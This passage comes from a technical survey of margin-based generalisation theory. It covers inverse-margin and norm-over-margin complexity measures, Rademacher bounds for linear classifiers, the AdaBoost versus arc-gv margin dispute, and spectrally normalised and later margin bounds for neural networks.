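| 0.05 | 0.43 | 5.3 |

A loss above 0.069 does not guarantee that γ is positive. Jiang and colleagues also trained a set of networks only to a loss of 0.1, and for that set they reported a median margin rather than the inverse of the 10th percentile. Their stopping rule used a loss estimated from 100 random batches, so some networks in the main set had losses somewhat above 0.01, and the guarantee for those networks is correspondingly weaker. Dziugaite and colleagues instead computed the loss over the whole training set.

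A mean loss of 0.01 sets a lower limit on γ but no upper limit. Suppose that 1% of the examples have a loss of 1 and the other 99% have margins of 50. The mean loss is still 0.01, but γ is now 50 and 1/γ² is 0.0004, about 500 times below the largest value that this loss allows. This happens because a few badly misclassified examples can account for nearly all of the mean loss, while γ does not depend on how badly the network does on the worst few per cent.

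Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a fixed loss rather than after a fixed number of epochs because some networks train faster than others. After the same number of epochs, the faster networks would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss itself could then predict the generalisation gap. The inverse margin could look like a good predictor simply because it varies with the loss. Stopping at nearly equal losses removes most of this effect, but the small differences in loss that remained in the 2019 study still correlated with the gap.

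### What the measure leaves out

The inverse margin, 1/γ², measures how confidently a network classifies its harder training examples. It uses the logits but not the weights that produced them, so multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 would cut it by a factor of 100 without changing any prediction.

Jiang and colleagues concede that, for this reason, the margin alone is not a sensible generalisation measure. They include it because it might still reveal something about how training went. This is reasonable as long as nobody rescales the weights by hand, because the networks in a comparison all come from ordinary training, and the scale each one reaches depends partly on its optimizer and settings. But a difference in 1/γ² between two networks could come from their weight scales, how well they separate the classes, or both.

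### Dividing a norm by the margin

Hybrid measures put the weight scale back by dividing a norm of the weights by the margin. The formulas below are the 2019 forms, where W_i is the weight matrix of layer i, d is the number of layers, and Π and Σ are the product and sum over all layers. ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms over margin | Π‖W_i‖₂² / γ² |
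| Main terms of the spectral bound | Π‖W_i‖₂² · Σ(‖W_j‖_F² / ‖W_j‖₂²) / γ² |
| Product of Frobenius norms over margin | Π‖W_i‖_F² / γ² |
| Sum of spectral norms over margin | d · (Π‖W_i‖₂² / γ²)^(1/d) |
| Sum of Frobenius norms over margin | d · (Π‖W_i‖_F² / γ²)^(1/d) |
| Path norm over margin | path norm / γ² |

The hybrid measure in the first row, the product of spectral norms over margin, is the inverse square of a normalised margin, which is γ divided by the product of the spectral norms. If a three-layer ReLU network without biases has spectral norms of 2, 3 and 1.5 and a γ of 4.5, the product of the norms is 9 and the hybrid is 81/20.25 = 4. Doubling all the weights multiplies both the product and γ by 8, so the hybrid is still 4, while the plain inverse margin, 1/γ², falls by a factor of 64.

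The spectral bound has another factor, the sum over layers of the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. For an ordinary weight matrix, this ratio is 1 if the matrix stretches vectors in only one direction, and it grows as the stretching spreads over more directions. A variant subtracts the value of W_j before training from W_j in the Frobenius norm, so a layer adds little to the sum if training hardly changed its weights.

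Jiang and colleagues added the "sum" versions because a product of norms almost always grows with depth. The spectral version is the sum of the squared spectral norms after scaling the weights until γ is 1 and rebalancing the layers until their norms are equal, neither of which changes any prediction. In the three-layer example, the result is 3 × 4^(1/3), or about 4.8. The sum and product versions rank networks of equal depth identically. They differ when depth varies, and the sum version depends much less on the margin in deep networks. Halving γ multiplies the product version by 4 at any depth, but raises the sum version by only 7% in a 20-layer network.

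The path norm is easy to compute by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all ones, and adding up the outputs.

Dziugaite and colleagues divide all these hybrids by n and take the square root, as they do for the inverse margin. For numerical stability, they also take the logarithm of all but the path-norm version, and this does not change any ranking. Every hybrid still has γ in the denominator, so the problem remains when γ is near zero. Nakai and colleagues divide the norm by the size of γ or by the floor ε, whichever is larger, which again treats margins of 5 and −5 as equal.

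Dividing a norm by the margin γ may change little if the norm varies much more than γ does. When Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing using SGD with momentum, the path norm fell steeply as the training set grew. The path norm divided by the margin fell with it, staying at about a tenth of its value. The two measures differ only by a factor of γ in their definitions, so γ must have stayed near 10 and almost all the change must have come from the norm.

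## Why a large margin limits error in linear classifiers and voting methods

The idea that large margins go with small generalisation gaps comes from a theorem about linear classifiers, which predict the sign of the score w·x. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Training examples and new examples come independently from one distribution.
- No input is longer than r.
- The weight vector is no longer than Λ.
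- Someone has chosen a margin threshold ρ before seeing the data.

Let s be the share of the n training examples with a margin below ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every classifier that meets the assumptions satisfies

error on unseen data ≤ s + 2rΛ/(ρ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Doubling w doubles the margins, but it also doubles Λ, the theorem's limit on the weights, so rescaling w gives no advantage. Dividing w by its length allows Λ = 1, and the margin is then the distance from the decision boundary.

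### Rademacher complexity

The training error of a classifier chosen before seeing the data is a fair estimate of its error on new examples. Training chooses a classifier because it fits the sample, which makes the estimate too low. The size of the gap depends on how many patterns the available classifiers can fit, including meaningless ones.

Rademacher complexity measures this ability. Toss a fair coin for each training input x_i and record σ_i = +1 or −1. Find the function f in the class F whose outputs agree best with the coins, and average the result over all possible tosses:

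R(F) = average over σ of [ largest value over f in F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i) ]

A class with a single function has complexity zero, because the function agrees with the coins only by chance, and this agreement averages to zero. If the functions output ±1 and can produce every pattern on the sample, the complexity is 1. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate the definition with a form of cross-validation. The coins split the training set at random into two parts, and the sum compares a classifier's errors on the two parts.

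### Deriving the bound

The derivation follows Bandeira and colleagues and has four steps.

The error count for an example jumps from 1 to 0 as its margin passes zero, so a tiny change in the score can flip it. The ramp loss replaces this jump with a gradual fall. It is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of ρ or more, and a straight line of slope −1/ρ in between. With ρ = 0.1, a margin of 0.03 gives a loss of 0.7. The ramp loss is never below the error count, so its average on new data is at least the error rate. Its average on the training set is at most s, the fraction of training examples with margins below ρ.

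Let D be the largest value, over all classifiers in the class, of the average ramp loss on new data minus the average on the training set. Changing one training example changes D by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality therefore implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, D is below its expected value plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

We can bound the average of D by replacing the new data with an imaginary second sample of n examples, called a "ghost" sample. Each training example and its ghost partner come from the same distribution, so swapping them at random makes no difference on average. These random swaps act as the coins σ_i, so the average of D is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses.

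The ramp stretches the difference between two scores by a factor of at most 1/ρ, so by Talagrand's contraction lemma, the complexity of the ramp losses is at most 1/ρ times that of the scores. The proof handles one example at a time. Averaging over the two outcomes of that example's coin flip leaves the difference between two classifiers' ramp losses, which is at most 1/ρ times the difference between their scores. The labels also drop out, because a fair ±1 coin flip multiplied by a fixed label of ±1 is still a fair coin flip.

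For a linear classifier, Σσ_i(w·x_i) equals w·(Σσ_i x_i). The w that maximises this has length Λ and points in the direction of Σσ_i x_i, so the complexity is Λ/n times the average length of that vector. The vector is a random walk of n steps, each no longer than r. The products σ_iσ_j with i ≠ j average to zero, so its average squared length is Σ‖x_i‖², which is at most nr². Its average length is therefore at most r√n, and the complexity is at most rΛ/√n.

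The middle term of the theorem is the product of 2, 1/ρ and rΛ/√n. Bandeira and colleagues give a larger last term, 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), because they use the complexity measured on the given sample. The bound rΛ/√n holds for every sample, so the smaller last term is enough here.

### The bound in numbers

With r = Λ = 1, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, a threshold of 0.1 gives a middle term of 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2 and a last term of 0.012. If 3% of the training examples have margins below 0.1 (s = 0.03), the error on unseen data is at most about 24%. At a threshold of 0.01, the middle term alone is 2, so the bound exceeds 100% and doesn't limit the error. The table gives the sum of the last two terms, and adding s gives the full bound.

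| Threshold ρ | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.20 |

Lowering the threshold can only reduce s, but it raises the middle term. A classifier gets a good bound if nearly all its training examples have margins above a fairly high threshold, and a few examples with small or negative margins weaken the bound only slightly.

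### Why the number of dimensions drops out

The bound does not depend on the number of input coordinates. The proof depends on the inputs only through how far a random walk ends from its start, which is about r√n for n steps of length r in any number of dimensions. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) calls margin-based learning a canonical case in which generalisation does not depend on the number of parameters, and starts from this independence to investigate which other spaces allow it.

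This seems to contradict the theory of VC dimension. Linear classifiers on p coordinates without a constant term have VC dimension p, and with enough coordinates they can fit any labels at all. The conflict disappears once the margin comes in. Suppose k inputs can receive every possible labelling with margins of at least ρ. For each pattern of signs σ, some allowed w then satisfies σ_i(w·x_i) ≥ ρ for all k inputs. Adding these up gives kρ ≤ Λ‖Σσ_i x_i‖. For at least one pattern the walk ends no further than r√k from the start, so

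k ≤ (rΛ/ρ)²

When inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1 (r = Λ = 1), linear classifiers can fit arbitrary labels with margin ρ = 0.1 on at most 100 inputs, whatever the dimension. At ρ = 0.01 the limit is 10,000. Ten thousand mutually perpendicular inputs of length 1 reach this limit, because a weight vector of length 1 can give them any labels with a margin of 0.01 each. A bound for n = 10,000 therefore cannot give a useful guarantee at that margin.

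### Choosing the threshold afterwards

In practice, people look at the margins first and then pick the threshold that gives the best bound, but the theorem requires a threshold fixed in advance. One solution is to list 100 thresholds beforehand (0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1) and prove the bound for each with a failure probability of 0.05%. All 100 bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%, so one can choose among them after seeing the data. In the example, this raises the last term only from 0.012 to 0.019, and the total at ρ = 0.1 from 0.21 to 0.22.

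The usual textbook version covers every threshold up to rΛ, not just those on a list. It spaces the thresholds by factors of two, which doubles the middle term. It also adds a term of √(ln log₂(2rΛ/ρ)/n), about 0.012 here. This version allows the robust margin as the threshold. That choice fixes s at about 0.1, so the bound cannot fall below roughly 10%.

### Voting methods and the boosting dispute

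A voting method trains many simple classifiers, called base classifiers, and takes a weighted vote. Its margin on an example is the correct class's share of the vote minus the largest share for any wrong class, so it lies between −1 and 1. With two classes, almost the same argument applies as for linear classifiers. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of classifiers can match random labels, and no weighted average of base classifiers matches them better than the best single base classifier does. The weighted votes therefore have the same Rademacher complexity as the base classifiers, regardless of how many base classifiers vote.

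AdaBoost, the best-known such method, trains its base classifiers one after another. Each round it raises the weights of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. A classifier with weighted error ε receives a vote of ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.3 the vote is 0.42, and AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by 1.53 and the others by 0.65 before rescaling. The misclassified examples then carry exactly half the total weight, so the next classifier must differ from the latest one to do better than chance.

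AdaBoost's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero. Early theory had predicted that AdaBoost would overfit if it ran for long, because the theory's error bound grew with the number of rounds. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) boosted decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of simple tests, on a letter-recognition task with 26 classes. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the combined classifier had more than two million tree nodes, but its test error had fallen to 3.1%.

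Training error could not explain the improvement, since it stayed at zero, but the margins had changed. After five rounds 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. Schapire and colleagues proved a two-class bound of the form

error on unseen data ≤ s + a constant × √(d·log²(n/d)/(nρ²) + log(1/δ)/n)

where d is the VC dimension of the base classifiers. The number of rounds does not appear. Their proof replaces the full vote with a small committee, drawn at random in proportion to the votes. If an example has a large margin, the committee almost always agrees with the full vote. For a threshold of 0.5, 10,000 examples and a million possible base classifiers, the proof uses a committee of about 105, even if the full vote has thousands of members.

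They also proved that AdaBoost raises small margins. If every base classifier has a weighted error of at most 40%, their formula implies that after 1,000 rounds at most 0.0035% of the training examples have margins of 0.05 or less. In a training set of 20,000, this means that no example has a margin that small.

#### Breiman's counterexample

If margins explain the success of AdaBoost, a method that produces larger margins should do better. Breiman (1999) tested this in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* with arc-gv, which works like AdaBoost but subtracts from each vote an amount that depends on the smallest margin so far. This drives the minimum margin towards the largest achievable value. Breiman also proved a sharper bound based on the minimum margin. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) gives the new bound's rate as ln n/n, compared with √(ln n/n) for the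 earlier bound.

The prediction failed. *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019) recounts that AdaBoost had lower test error than arc-gv, even though arc-gv had better margins on 98% of the training data. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

Reyzin and Schapire repeated the comparison in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). Breiman had limited every tree to a fixed number of leaves so that AdaBoost and arc-gv would use equally complex base classifiers. Reyzin and Schapire did the same, with 16 leaves per tree and 500 rounds of boosting, but also measured the trees' depth. Each cell in the table gives AdaBoost's result first and arc-gv's second, averaged over ten trials.

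| Dataset | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

On all five datasets, arc-gv had a larger minimum margin and a higher test error than AdaBoost, as Breiman had found. It also built deeper trees. Deeper trees form a larger class, and the margin bound gets worse as the base classifiers get more complex, so the bound no longer predicts a lower test error for arc-gv. The gap between training and test error for individual trees was also larger with arc-gv, which is consistent with their greater complexity. On the breast cancer data the gap was 4.1 points for arc-gv and 3.5 for AdaBoost,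 and it was also larger for arc-gv on the other four datasets.

Depth explains some of these rows well but others poorly. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv made nearly twice as many errors even though its trees were only 0.06 levels deeper. The largest difference in test error, on the ionosphere data, comes from test sets of just 36 examples.

Reyzin and Schapire then switched to decision stumps, which are trees with a single test and so cannot differ in depth. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five datasets, though some differences were tiny. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three. But AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large on every dataset, for example 0.27 against 0.07 on the breast cancer data. With base-classifier complexity fixed, arc-gv had increased the minimum margin by reducing the margins of most other examples.

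The evidence against the minimum margin as a predictor is strong. The case for the whole distribution is weaker, because Reyzin and Schapire found the difference in tree depth only after the original prediction had failed. The experiments don't contradict the theorem itself. Schapire and colleagues had said that their bounds become meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples, and these experiments used between 315 and 1,000.

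#### Bounds that use more of the distribution

Later theorems replaced the smallest margin with other measures of the margin distribution. In 2011 Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a bound sharper than Breiman's, based on an "equilibrium margin" that depends on the whole distribution. On benchmark data, AdaBoost usually had a larger equilibrium margin and a lower test error than LP-AdaBoost, which maximises the minimum margin. A 2013 bound by Gao and Zhou uses the k-th smallest margin for any k. This gives some theoretical support for using a low percentile instead of the minimum, at least for voting methods.

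Even the whole margin distribution may not be enough to explain test error. *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory in Explaining the Performance* (2019) reports that improving a voting classifier's margin distribution while keeping its complexity fixed can fail to reduce test error.

### How tight the theory is now

If every training example clears the threshold, so that s = 0, the error limit can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Researchers have spent more than 25 years removing logarithmic factors from this faster rate. The table gives the main term for r = Λ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, without the constant factor or the confidence term.

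| Result | Main term | Value without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, 1999 | ln²n/(ρ²n) | 0.85 |
| Grønlund and colleagues, 2020 | ln n/(ρ²n) | 0.092 |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | ln(eρ²n)/(ρ²n) | 0.056 |
| Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026 (support vector machine only) | 1/(ρ²n) | 0.010 |

Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, settled the question for linear classifiers in general. ("Halfspace" is another name for a linear classifier, which cuts the input space in two.) Their bound also covers training sets in which some margins fall short. With unit-length weights, inputs no longer than 1, and s as the share of margins at or below ρ, it is

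error on unseen data ≤ s + c·[ √( s·( ln(e/s)/(ρ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eρ²n)/(ρ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ]

where c is a constant that they do not specify. The square root vanishes when s = 0, which leaves the fast rate. When s is a fixed fraction such as 0.1, the square root dominates and the rate is again 1/(ρ√n), as in the Rademacher bound. Grønlund and colleagues had already constructed distributions on which some linear classifier does this badly, so nobody can improve the formula by more than a constant factor. The gain over their 2020 upper bound is modest, as Larsen and Schalburg admit. With s = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the main part of the square-root term shrinks by a factor of about 1.7.

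These limits apply to every linear classifier with large margins, including badly chosen ones. In *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026) consider only the support vector machine, which maximises the minimum margin. They remove the last logarithmic factor by proving that its error is at most C·(r²/γ_min² + ln(1/δ))/n, where γ_min is the smallest distance from a training point to the boundary and r is the length of the longest training input.

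The constant C in the newer bound can be as low as 648. With r = 1, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 6.7, which is too large to rule out any error rate, while the plain Rademacher bound is 0.21. The newer bound becomes tighter than the older one only at about ten million examples.

The theory of AdaBoost has reached a similar point. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) dealt with the case of finitely many base classifiers. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, then proved a margin bound for any class of finite VC dimension d, using an idea that came out of exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. If every base classifier beats guessing by at least a, so that its weighted error is at most ½ − a, the error of AdaBoost is at most a constant times

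d·ln(na²/d)/(na²) + ln(1/δ)/n

An earlier lower bound matches this upper bound over a wide range of n, d and a. Other ways of combining base classifiers avoid the logarithm. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) shows that a majority vote among three large-margin classifiers achieves the best possible expected error.

All these results are tight in the sense that some distribution makes the error as large as the formula allows, up to a constant. On an ordinary dataset the error may be far smaller, so although a large margin is enough to limit the error, a classifier with a small margin can still be accurate.

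### A norm that predicts error without causing it

A support vector machine chooses the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score margin of at least 1. The smallest distance to the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, so the bound can be written with the norm alone, as a constant times r²‖w‖²/n plus a confidence term. Dziugaite and colleagues use this case to warn against reading a bound as a causal explanation. (They print the rate as r‖w‖/n, without the squares that Hanneke and Kontorovich prove.)

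Doubling the weights after training changes no prediction, so the error on new data stays the same, but r²‖w‖² quadruples. The norm therefore predicts the error because both depend on the data, and cannot be its cause. If the two classes lie close together, the support vector machine needs a longer weight vector to separate them with a score margin of 1, and new examples are more likely to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The prediction holds only for weights left as this training method produced them.

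The best explanation of low error also depends on which cases it has to cover. When there are far more training examples than coordinates, the VC dimension is enough to guarantee a low error for any linear classifier that separates the training data, so the explanation doesn't need the margin. If the number of coordinates grows and the support vector machine keeps generalising equally well, the margin can explain this where the VC dimension cannot.

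The inverse margin 1/γ² has the opposite weakness because it leaves out the norm. Breiman's arc-gv experiment is closer to a causal test than rescaling the weights, because he changed the training rule to raise the minimum margin. The error went up, but the new rule also changed the trees, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the margin.

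## Margin bounds for neural networks and the objections to them

A linear classifier's margin is large or small relative to the length of its weight vector. A neural network has a weight matrix in every layer, and margin bounds for networks differ mainly in how they combine these matrices into a single scale for the margin.

The best-known bound is the one that Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2017. Take a ReLU network with L layers and weight matrices A₁ to A_L. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every such network and every threshold ρ > 0 satisfy

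error on unseen data ≤ s + Õ( ‖X‖·R·ln W / (ρn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

R = Π‖A_i‖₂ · ( Σ ( ‖A_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖A_i‖₂ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

- s is the share of training examples with margins of at most ρ.
- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared input lengths. If no input is longer than r, it is at most r√n, and the main term becomes rR/(ρ√n), the same form as in the linear bound.
- R is the spectral complexity, which takes the place of the weight vector's length. Its first factor, the product of the layers' spectral norms, limits how far the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. Activation functions other than ReLU contribute their own stretch factors to the product.
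- M_i is a reference matrix chosen before seeing the data. Zero is adequate for AlexNet. The identity matrix suits residual networks, whose layers pass their inputs on with small changes.
- ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors, so a layer costs more the further its weights lie from the reference.
- W is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer. It enters only through its logarithm. The symbol Õ hides constants and further logarithms.

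R does not include the number of weights or the number of classes, but its second factor can still be very large. Suppose each of ten layers is a 512 × 512 rotation, the inputs have length 1 and the reference matrices are zero. Every spectral norm is 1, so their product is also 1. Each layer has 512 units with incoming weight vectors of length 1, so the second factor is 10^1.5 × 512, or about 16,000. With 50,000 examples, the main term is about 72/ρ, before constants and logarithms. No margin in this network can exceed 1.41, so the term is at least 51 for any threshold ρ that an example's margin could reach, and the bound is vacuous.

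The first factor, the product of the layers' spectral norms, is sensitive to depth. Raising each of ten spectral norms from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the product by 1.5^10, or about 58. If the second factor stays the same, keeping the bound unchanged would require margins 58 times as large or about 3,300 times as many training examples. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling all the weights by 1.5 does not loosen the bound, because the margins also grow 58-fold. The bound loosens when the spectral norms grow because the layers stretch their inputs more in directions that add little to the margins.

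Some dependence on the product of spectral norms is unavoidable in this kind of proof. Bartlett and colleagues show that if a class of ReLU networks is restricted only by a limit on that product, its Rademacher complexity grows at least in proportion to the limit.

### How the proof works

As in the linear case, the proof starts with the ramp loss and needs the Rademacher complexity of the class. For linear classifiers, a formula gives the weight vector that best matches a set of coin tosses, but no such formula exists for networks, so Bartlett and colleagues count how many essentially different networks there are. They do this with a cover at scale ε, which is a finite list of possible outputs on the training inputs that includes an entry within ε of every network's outputs. If a short list is enough, the class cannot match many random patterns.

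The proof begins with a single layer, whose output is a weighted average of fixed building blocks. An average of k blocks drawn at random approximates this output with an error that shrinks as 1/√k. If the layer's norm is at most a and its inputs have total size b, about (ab/ε)² blocks are enough to reduce the error to ε. With N blocks to choose from, the logarithm of the number of possible averages is about (ab/ε)²·ln N.

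They then work through the layers in order. Approximating one layer introduces an error, which the later layers can stretch by at most the product of their spectral norms, and this gives the product in the bound. A list for the whole network needs an entry for every combination of choices, so the lengths of the lists multiply and their logarithms add, which gives the sum over layers. The list is shortest when larger errors are allowed in the layers that need more entries for the same accuracy, and the best split of the error among the layers produces the exponents 2/3 and 3/2.

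Finally, Dudley's entropy integral, a standard formula, combines the list lengths at all scales into an upper bound on Rademacher complexity. The slope of the ramp contributes the factor 1/ρ. Covering all the logits together, rather than one class at a time, avoids a factor of √K that appears in earlier proofs, where K is the number of classes.

### What normalisation revealed in AlexNet

In Bartlett and colleagues' AlexNet experiments, raw margins on CIFAR-10 looked alike for true and random labels, and only normalised margins separated the two. During training, the product of spectral norms rose along with the gap between test and training error for both kinds of label, while the Euclidean norm of the weights did not track the gap closely. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The distribution of normalised margins stabilised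 even though the weights did not.

The normalised margins also ordered several tasks by difficulty. Margins on MNIST, an easy benchmark of handwritten digits, were much larger than on CIFAR-10. With random labels, MNIST margins were smaller than those on CIFAR-10 with true labels, and slightly smaller even than those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay barely changed the margins, which fits its small effect on test error.

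Telling true labels from random ones is an easy test, since the generalisation gaps differ by tens of percentage points. CIFAR-100, with its 100 image classes, is a harder case. Its normalised margins looked about as bad as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues point out that test error on CIFAR-100 was also large. However, a network can learn real patterns from true CIFAR-100 labels but not from random ones, and the normalised margins did not reflect this difference.

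### Later bounds

#### Noise in the weights

In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) proved a similar bound more simply. They added random noise to the weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did, but used the margin to transfer the guarantee from the noisy network back to the original one. The noise must be small enough that, at least half the time, it changes every logit by less than ρ/4 on every allowed input. A margin is a difference between two logits, so it then changes by less than ρ/2, and an example with a margin above ρ keeps its label.

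The penalty is again the statistical distance from a distribution fixed in advance. If that distribution is Gaussian noise centred on zero, the distance is the squared length of the weight vector divided by twice the noise variance. Doubling the margin threshold allows noise with twice the standard deviation, which cuts the distance to a quarter. This is one reason the inverse square of the margin appears in complexity measures.

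To find how much noise a network tolerates, they prove that if every layer changes by at most 1/L of its spectral norm, the output moves by at most

e · r · Π‖A_i‖₂ · Σ( ‖U_i‖₂ / ‖A_i‖₂ )

where U_i is the change in layer i and e is 2.718. For layers of width h, the resulting bound is s plus a term of order

√( r²L²h·ln(Lh) · Π‖A_i‖₂² · Σ(‖A_i‖_F²/‖A_i‖₂²) / (ρ²n) )

plus a small confidence term. The product and the sum, divided by the squared margin, are the "main terms of the spectral bound" among the hybrid measures of 2019.

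Neyshabur and colleagues concede that the revised version of the 2017 bound by Bartlett and colleagues is strictly better than theirs. They also compare their bound with one based on VC dimension. Even if the margin offsets the whole product of norms, their bound is smaller than the VC bound only when each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. For L = 10 layers of h = 512 units, √(h/L) is about 7, but a rotation's Frobenius norm is 22.6 times its spectral norm. Their bound therefore improves on the VC bound only if each layer stretches its inputs strongly in relatively few directions.

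#### Less dependence on size

Older bounds that used Frobenius norms included a factor of 2^L, where L is the number of layers, even if every norm was 1. Their proofs removed one layer at a time, and each step doubled the bound. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, carry out the same steps inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end. This turns the product of twos into a sum, so 2^L becomes √(2·ln 2·L) + 1. For ten layers, the factor falls from 1,024 to 4.7.

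They also prove a bound that depends on neither depth nor width, provided that the product of the Frobenius norms stays below a constant and the product of the spectral norms does not get too close to zero. To argue that such a bound should exist, they give the extreme example of a ReLU network with one unit in each layer. However deep this network is, it computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit, so its depth should not loosen the bound. But their bound shrinks more slowly as data is added, at a rate of n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

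Golowich and colleagues call the condition on the norms "quite restrictive in practice". If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the bound again grows as 2^L. For ten 512 × 512 rotation matrices, the product of the Frobenius norms is about 3.5 × 10^13. Golowich and colleagues also construct a lower bound that grows with the square root of the width when only the spectral norms are limited, so limiting those norms alone cannot make the bound independent of network size.

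A bound that does not depend on size can also require a lot of data. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a case where the number of examples needed for accuracy ε, with weights of norm at most B, does not depend on size but is exponential in about B²/ε². With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is of order 100.

#### A margin for all layers at once

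Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, change the definition of the margin instead of its normaliser. Their all-layer margin allows a disturbance δ_i at the output of every layer and measures it relative to the length of that layer's input. The margin is the smallest combined size, √(Σ‖δ_i‖²), that makes the network misclassify the example. With a single linear layer and one output, this is the output margin divided by the length of the input. For networks that fit every training example, they prove

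error on unseen data ≲ (ΣC_i/√n) · √(average of 1/m_i²) · log²n + smaller terms

where C_i measures the complexity of layer i's weights and m_i is the all-layer margin of example i. The complexities add up, so the formula contains no product over layers. It also averages over examples. If 99% of the margins are 2 and 1% are 0.1, the square root is 1.1, whereas a bound based on the smallest margin would have 10 in its place.

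Part of the difficulty now lies in computing the new margin. An exact value requires finding the smallest set of disturbances that flips each prediction, and a search can only give an upper bound on the true margin. Wei and Ma therefore bound the margin from below, using the output margin, the sizes of the hidden features and the slopes between layers. The resulting generalisation bound avoids exponential growth with depth as long as those quantities are moderate on the training data.

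#### Average slope instead of worst-case stretch

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, replace the product of norms with the geometric complexity. This is the average over the data of the sum of the squared slopes of every logit with respect to every input coordinate. It measures how steep the network is where the data lie rather than in the worst case. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it rose with the gap between test and training error. Dividing it by the margin removed most of the later growth, much as it did for the spectral norms in AlexNet.

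Their theorem requires the input distribution to satisfy a Poincaré inequality, meaning that a function with small slopes cannot vary much across the data. For K classes and a mean output of zero, the bound is

s + 36·√(Gκ/δ)·√(Kπ)/(ρn) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where G limits the geometric complexity and κ is the constant in the Poincaré inequality.

The theorem cannot be right as printed. Suppose 10,000 inputs have a million independent Gaussian coordinates each, for which κ = 1, and coin tosses decide the labels. Every classifier errs on half of all new examples. The inputs are about 1,000 long and nearly perpendicular, so a weight vector w of length 1 can give every training example a score w·x of about 10 with the correct sign. Using w·x/√2 and −w·x/√2 as the two logits gives a geometric complexity of 1 and margins of about 14. At 95% confidence, the formula then limits the error to about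 4%, but the true error is 50%. The linear bound still holds because it depends on the length of the inputs, which makes it exceed 100%. The ResNet-18 curves are still evidence that the measure follows the gap, though no theorem supports them.

#### Networks trained by gradient descent

Other theorems cover only the networks that gradient descent produces, rather than every network with small norms. They represent each input by the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at the random initialisation. These gradients are the features of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes very wide networks whose weights move little in training. The main assumption is that some unit vector in weight space separates the training examples on these features with a margin of at least γ₀. The papers write this margin as γ, but it is not the robust margin.

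*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) gave an error rate of 1/(γ₀²√n) for networks with one hidden layer. The same paper notes that random labels would destroy such a margin. Two results from 2025 extend the faster rate of 1/(γ₀²n) to deep networks.

| Result | Activation | Rate | Width needed | Width for L = 3, γ₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
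| Taheri and colleagues | smooth | e^O(L)/(γ₀²n) | 1/γ₀^(6L+4) | 10^22 |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU | L⁶/(γ₀²n) | L^16/γ₀^8 | 4 × 10^15 |

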